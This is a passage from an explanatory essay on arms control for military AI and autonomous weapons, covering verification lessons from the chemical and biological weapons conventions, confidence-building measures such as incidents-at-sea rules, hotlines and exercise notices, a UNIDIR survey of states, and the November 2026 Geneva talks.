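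Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that engagement records, routine inspections and national intelligence would together make the risks of cheating outweigh its uncertain military benefits. Their argument is more convincing for a state that wants to use autonomous drones regularly than for one that plans to use them once, in a surprise attack. If a rival switched thousands of drones to autonomous attack on the first day of a war, proof of the violation six months later would be of little military use. Gubrud and Altmann consider their scheme sufficient for weapons aimed at people and non-strategic military targets, but say that strategic threats may require stronger measures.

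No world police force would punish a state that violated limits on autonomous weapons. As *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains, states mostly enforce arms control through reciprocity, by building the weapon themselves if a rival does. A state that could switch its own drones to autonomous mode within days would lose less by waiting for proof of a violation than one that needed years to catch up. Software that is easy to change therefore makes both cheating and responding easier, though a quick response would not help if the first attack were decisive.

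### Lessons from chemical and biological weapons

Verification in other fields has also been partial. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Others only let parties raise concerns or relied on states to report on themselves. The strongest allowed an independent body to check compliance. States made 17 agreements of that kind in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

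The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one of the strongest verification systems of any arms control treaty. Its inspectors visit civilian chemical plants as well as military sites, and by 2023 they had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles members had declared. The convention also offers a practical way to ease the trade-off between transparency and security. One member can demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice, but the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and remove secret papers as long as it makes a reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. No state has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the arrangement would work between hostile powers.

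These powers did not stop Syria from cheating. It joined the convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but later used sarin and chlorine. International investigators attributed several attacks to its air force, using samples, witness accounts, munition fragments and flight data. Their findings left the government's denials with little credibility and gave other states grounds for sanctions.

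The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president did not admit the real cause until 1992. Negotiators later drafted a verification protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching determined cheats.

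Wan and colleagues see military AI as closer to biological weapons, because developers can use civilian equipment and leading powers oppose binding rules. The comparison fits small drones and their software. The Biological Weapons Convention has been of some use even without verification. Almost no government now claims a right to have biological weapons, so a state that wants them has to hide its work and risk exposure by defectors. Gubrud and Altmann also note that states generally respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no verification either. Those weapons are probably easier to give up than autonomous drones, because they offer less military advantage.

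States that want something closer to the chemical model could start before the technology is complete. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an early, incomplete system with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly if governments later find the political will. The recommendation concerns large computing sites, but it applies even more strongly to engagement records. Investigators can sometimes find traces of sarin in soil or blood weeks after an attack, whereas an autonomous strike may leave no comparable trace of who made the decision. The recorders would therefore have to be in place before the first disputed strike.

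## Transparency measures that could build confidence between states

States that cannot agree on a treaty, or verify one, can still take smaller steps to avoid a war that neither side wants. For example, two navies could agree how their uncrewed boats will behave when they meet, and each could see whether the other's boats followed the rules. Governments have used confidence-building measures like this for decades, with mixed results. To judge whether a measure is useful, it helps to ask whether rivals would accept it, whether it reveals anything new, whether they can check it, and whether it reduces a specific risk.

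### The Vienna Document

During the Cold War, European governments worried that a military exercise might turn into a surprise attack. According to Puscas's UNIDIR study, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, 35 states agreed in Helsinki in 1975 to exchange information about major military activities. The Vienna Document of 1990 added yearly data exchanges and on-site inspections. It now applies to the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and nearly all of them supplied data in most years before 2022.

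Each state lists its units and their locations, troops and major weapons. It normally gives 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops, and invites observers if there are 13,000 or more. Other states can inspect an area or visit a unit to compare it with the declared data, but no state has to accept more than three inspections a year.

States can avoid some of the Vienna Document's duties by staying just below a threshold. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced that about 12,700 troops would take part in their Zapad exercise, slightly too few to require observers. NATO governments thought the real number was several times higher. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document to demand an explanation for the Russian forces gathering near its border. Russia stayed away from the meeting that followed and invaded days later. It has since stopped supplying its yearly data. Russia's refusal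 to explain gave other governments useful evidence, but the document could not restrain a state that had decided to attack.

To cover military AI, the Vienna Document would need thresholds based on the number of machines as well as troops. An exercise in which 600 soldiers controlled 5,000 armed drones would fall far below the current troop threshold. States could also add armed uncrewed vehicles to the data exchange, as Altmann suggests, and declare whether each model can choose its own target after launch. Inspectors could count the larger vehicles but could not confirm what states declared about target selection. Any change requires consensus, and Russia resisted updating the document even before 2022. China does not participate in it, so Asian states would have to negotiate their own version.

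### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, after Iraq had built up a large arsenal of imported weapons and invaded Kuwait. Each year the UN invites every government to report its imports and exports in seven categories of weapons, from battle tanks to missiles. Governments may also report the weapons they already hold and those they buy from domestic manufacturers. More than 170 states have reported at least once, but yearly participation peaked at 126, for transfers in 2001. In recent years it has usually been roughly 40 to 70.

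A buyer and a seller should both report the same transfer, so readers can compare the two entries, although nobody inspects the weapons. If one state reports exporting 20 tanks and the other reports importing 14, either at least one of them has made a mistake or they counted differently. Political disputes can interrupt reporting. China stopped reporting in the late 1990s because the United States had included arms sales to Taiwan in its reports, and did not resume until 2007.

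The UN Register of Conventional Arms already covers armed drones that fire missiles or drop bombs. A loitering munition is harder to classify because the drone is itself the weapon. It might count as a missile if it can fly at least 25 kilometres. States could add a category for loitering munitions, but that would not cover software. If an army bought an update that let 1,000 of its existing drones choose their own targets, it would have no new drone imports to report.

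States also have no firm commitment to report weapons they make for themselves, which make up most of the American, Chinese and Russian arsenals. An expanded Register would therefore be more useful for tracking the spread of armed drones to other countries than for reassuring the main rivals.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes collided. In 1972 the two governments agreed on rules of behaviour that did not limit the number or type of ships either navy could have. Ships had to keep clear of each other and use agreed signals, and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. Each navy would give a few days' warning of activities that might endanger shipping, and officers from both met every year to discuss complaints in private.

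American officials counted more than 100 incidents a year between the US and Soviet navies in the late 1960s, and about 40 a year soon after the two countries signed the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Relations between the two governments also improved in this period, so the agreement may not explain the whole decline. But Moscow later signed similar agreements with about a dozen other countries, which suggests that navies found them useful.

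The agreement required the two navies to reveal almost no secrets, and a captain could see whether the other ship had broken a rule. Both navies also wanted to protect their own sailors. That motive is weaker when a ship or aircraft has no crew. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and then struck its propeller. The pilot might have been more careful around a crewed aircraft.

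### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

The best-known plan for updating the 1972 agreement is the "international autonomous incidents agreement" proposed in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for CNAS, a Washington think tank. Scharre had led the group that drafted the original Pentagon directive, and Horowitz later became the official responsible for the 2023 version. Their proposal mainly covers the air and the sea. States would agree on how autonomous vehicles should behave near each other, share information before sending them into disputed areas, and set up a way for their militaries to ask each other questions, possibly including a hotline.

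Horowitz and Scharre point out that other states can observe how a vehicle behaves even if they cannot see its code. If a Chinese boat turns away from an American one as the rules require, the Americans do not need to know whether an operator or a program steered it, which is the hardest question for outsiders to answer. An incidents agreement can therefore work without that information.

A state could announce on its own that its autonomous vehicles may fire only if someone fires at them first. If its rivals did the same, none of their vehicles should start a fight unless its software mistakes something harmless for an attack. Suppose armed boats from two navies meet 2,000 times a year, and each boat has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making that mistake at each meeting. The chance that at least one boat fires by mistake during the year is about 33 percent, and the rule would then allow the other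 to fire back. A better rule would require a boat to withdraw and contact a person before returning fire, though a navy that followed it would lose some boats in a real attack.

States also break rules that put them at too great a disadvantage. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of submarines in the First World War, which could not follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous incidents have continued. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, recommended going further, with confidence-building measures between the two countries that would include military AI. He cited the 1972 agreement as a model.

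### Marks, notices, hotlines and test standards

Armed forces could also mark their autonomous vehicles with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal. A fighter pilot can already tip a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath, but an opponent could not verify a light that means "autonomous" just by looking at it. If software can switch a drone in and out of autonomous mode, the light would have to change with the setting, and the drone's owner might leave the wrong light on to deceive an enemy. The CNAS paper warns that a signal which others trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal. A simpler mark meaning "nobody aboard" would be more practical, because crews nearby would at least know not to expect a human response.

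States could keep autonomous systems out of certain places, such as a demilitarised zone or an airline route. Observers would struggle to enforce this if remotely controlled drones could still enter, because the two look the same. A ban on all uncrewed vehicles there would be easier to check. But governments may refuse to keep their forces out of territory they claim, and disputed territory is where an accident would be most dangerous.

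States could announce tests of military AI in advance, as more than 140 have promised to do for launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets under the Hague Code of Conduct. Major powers can detect many of these launches by satellite and compare them with the notices. But a test of targeting software looks like an ordinary drone flight, so a rival could not tell whether a state had announced all its tests. Notices would work better for large swarm exercises near a border, which a neighbour could observe and might otherwise mistake for an attack. The state giving notice would lose some secrecy, because its rival would know when and where to send spy planes.

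A hotline would help after something had gone wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. If an American drone fired on a Chinese ship by mistake, American officials could use a hotline to explain that it had malfunctioned. They would say the same after a deliberate attack, so the explanation alone would give China little reason to believe them. It would be more convincing if they also recalled every drone of that model from the area, which China could see. A hotline is useful only if the other side answers, and China declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

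Shared test standards would address a different danger, that armies afraid of falling behind will use AI before testing it properly. Governments could publish how they organise their tests, or agree on what a good test includes, without revealing the results. Outsiders could not check whether a state followed the standards. Horowitz and Scharre also acknowledge that better tests would help rivals build more effective weapons.

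Governments could also exchange their policies and legal review procedures. The United States would reveal little, since its Directive 3000.09 is already public, but China and Russia could reveal a good deal by publishing equivalents. States might, however, stop submitting this information. Puscas describes this problem in the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members submit few and inconsistent declarations. Some lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the bigger cause. Honest errors can also increase suspicion if they make a declaration contradict public information.

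### UNIDIR's survey of states

In late May 2024, UNIDIR asked delegates from a select group of states, with every UN regional group represented, to score possible measures for AI in international security. They scored each measure from 1 to 4 for political acceptability, then for expected impact. The table gives the average scores for ten of the measures.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
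| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold talks between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Pay for the training of legal reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish an outline of legal review procedures | 3.0 | 3.3 |
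| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Set up a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Set up a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

A national strategy was the most acceptable option, and a government can write one by itself and fill it with general promises. Delegates expected agreed principles for high-risk uses to have the most impact, but these would hold governments to more specific commitments, which may explain their lower score for acceptability. Military talks scored well on both acceptability and expected impact. States were more willing to pay for training in legal reviews than to describe their own. The low scores for new bodies partly reflect worries about duplicated work and the burden on small delegations.

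Puscas calls the results illustrative and warns that a larger group might have answered differently. The workshop kept individual views anonymous, so readers cannot tell how any major military power voted. An average can hide opposition from the states whose agreement matters most. If 18 of 20 delegates gave a measure a 4 and the other two, from rival powers, gave it a 1, it would score 3.7, as high as any measure in the survey, and still fail. The survey also did not ask about marking vehicles, giving notice of tests or opening a hotline.

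### Declarations, summits and nuclear weapons

Britain, France, Israel and Ukraine, among others, have endorsed the US-led Political Declaration, but China, Russia and India have not. Endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. The declaration provides for no inspectors, reporting deadline or penalty. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn, but the Trump administration has rescinded other Biden-era guidance on military AI and shown less interest in joint declarations. For now, the declaration serves mainly as a public standard that critics can cite against the states that endorsed it.

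A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a modest call to action. A similar number endorsed a longer "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed a list of 20 principles, and the United States and China declined. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrain themselves while their opponents go ahead.

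American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, so the main new development was China's commitment. No procedure for checking the commitment is public, and there is no good public evidence that later talks have produced one.

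The Lima statement was relatively easy to make. Horowitz and Scharre had argued in the CNAS paper that cheating on such a promise would do other states little harm, because most governments would make it only if it matched their existing plans. They also noted that a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might want a system that retaliates automatically, and might be more tempted to launch early without one. They suggested a further ban on uncrewed nuclear-armed bombers and submarines, which would be somewhat easier to verify. Neither promise would cover warning software. After a false alarm of incoming missiles, a president would still decide how to respond, but with bad information and only a few minutes to think.

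The UN also held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, for which Human Rights Watch prepared its call for a moratorium on AI targeting. The exchanges covered uses beyond autonomous weapons and let states without advanced programmes raise concerns with states that have them. Many delegations regard taking part in such talks as a confidence-building measure. It is a weak one by the four tests, because states can take part without revealing anything.

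### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

The main attempt to agree on binding rules took place at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). There seemed to be plenty of support, since 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons on 29 October.

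The supporters mainly argued that the existing laws of war leave a gap and that delay is dangerous. The Red Cross does not think these laws deal adequately with the specific risks of autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), and in ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) it urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians exposed to fast-moving technology. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, according to Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026).

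The United States, Russia and Israel replied that existing law is sufficient. The United States preferred voluntary guidelines and proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Russia cited its earlier paper, which argued for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, Jurist reports. These positions have a reasonable basis. If nobody can verify a ban, a state that obeys it may be at a disadvantage against one that cheats, and the laws of war already forbid attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. But the United States and Russia are also developing these weapons and want to remain free to do so, so their legal argument also serves their military plans.

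Britain, France and Germany sought a compromise by proposing negotiations that left the legal status open. Under the consensus rule, any one of the convention's 128 parties could block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty, but the wording of the final decision is not in dispute. In the draft at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

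Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument and about a dozen that oppose one. During the conference, it recorded 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. The opponents are isolated, but the treaty's supporters would have to leave the convention to use their majority, and the states with the most advanced weapons might not follow them.

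The experts who meet in 2027 and 2028 could still agree on transparency measures, although supporters and opponents of a treaty want them for different reasons. Puscas found that states' views on such measures tend to follow their views on a treaty. Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insist that voluntary measures must not replace binding rules. Russia has supported the measures without linking them to a treaty, and Türkiye wanted to give them priority. Treaty supporters have more reason to worry under the new mandate that voluntary measures will replace a treaty, because such measures may be all that Russia and the United States will accept.

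The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. Legal reviews are one of the main ways a state applies that law to new weapons, so both countries could support their argument by publishing how their reviews deal with autonomous ones.

### Comparing the measures

The table applies the four tests to the main proposals. The judgements about acceptance assume the poor relations of late 2026.

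| Measure | Would rivals accept it? | Would it reveal anything new? | Could others check it? | What risk would it reduce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of policies | Probably | Little from the United States, more from China and Russia | The text but not the practice | Misreading a rival's rules |
| Exchange of legal review procedures | Perhaps in outline | Yes, from most states | No | Use of unlawful weapons |
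| Shared test standards | Perhaps | A little | Not without test results | Accidents with poorly tested weapons |
| Notice of large drone exercises | Perhaps | Time, place and size | Partly, by satellite and radio monitoring | Mistaking an exercise for an attack |
| Marking autonomous vehicles | Unlikely | Only if the marks are honest | No | Misjudging a vehicle at close range |
| Incident hotline | Probably, though they may not answer | Yes, during a crisis | Partly, from what the forces do next | Escalation after a malfunction |
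| Rules for encounters | Perhaps, with the 1972 agreement as a model | Very little | Yes, for visible behaviour | Collisions and accidental shooting |
| Inventory of armed uncrewed vehicles | Unlikely | Yes | Larger vehicles only | Overestimating a rival's forces |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Yes, as a statement | Very little | No | Automatic launch by mistake |

No measure passes all four tests, and the first two often conflict, because governments prefer measures that reveal little. Rules for encounters are still the best place to start. They address a specific danger and any breach would be visible, so it matters less that they reveal almost nothing. A hotline would make them more useful, because no set of rules will cover every malfunction. States could then give notice of large drone exercises, beginning with those close to a border or a disputed sea.

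Exchanging policies and legal procedures is worth pursuing because it would show whether states mean the same thing by "human control" and give each state's legislators a text to hold their government to. It would do little to reassure a rival that expects to be deceived. Marking has the weakest case, since a dishonest mark would be easy to apply and might get somebody killed.

### Could transparency help an enemy?

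Many officers would object that any openness helps the other side. It could expose a weapon's faults or remove the uncertainty that a weaker state depends on. If a rival fears that such a state has 3,000 armed drones when it has only 300, an accurate inventory could invite an attack. Announcing a successful swarm exercise may also persuade a neighbour to build a swarm of its own.

This objection is a good reason to keep test results, failure conditions and some inventories secret. It is a weaker argument against notices and hotlines, which reveal little about how a weapon works. The risk of imitation is also reduced because manufacturers advertise their drones and rivals can study those used in Ukraine. A notice of an exercise would add little to what a competent intelligence service already knows about the technology.

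Helping a rival to test its weapons is a harder case, because better tests would make its drones more dangerous in a war but less likely to start one by accident. A government that thinks war with that rival is unlikely, but whose forces meet the rival's drones every week, should probably prefer them to be reliable, while one that expects an invasion next year might reasonably prefer them to fail. The CNAS paper leaves each state to weigh these risks, and suggests that states share how they organise tests rather than technical methods that would improve a rival's weapons.

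Rules of behaviour can also expose a weakness. If American boats always turned away from an approaching vessel, China could use a line of fishing boats to push them out of a disputed area without firing a shot. The rules would therefore have to apply equally to both sides, cover civilian vessels acting on a government's orders, and let an operator take over when someone was exploiting them. The two navies could begin with a trial in one stretch of sea and meet after a year to review complaints, as American and Soviet officers did.
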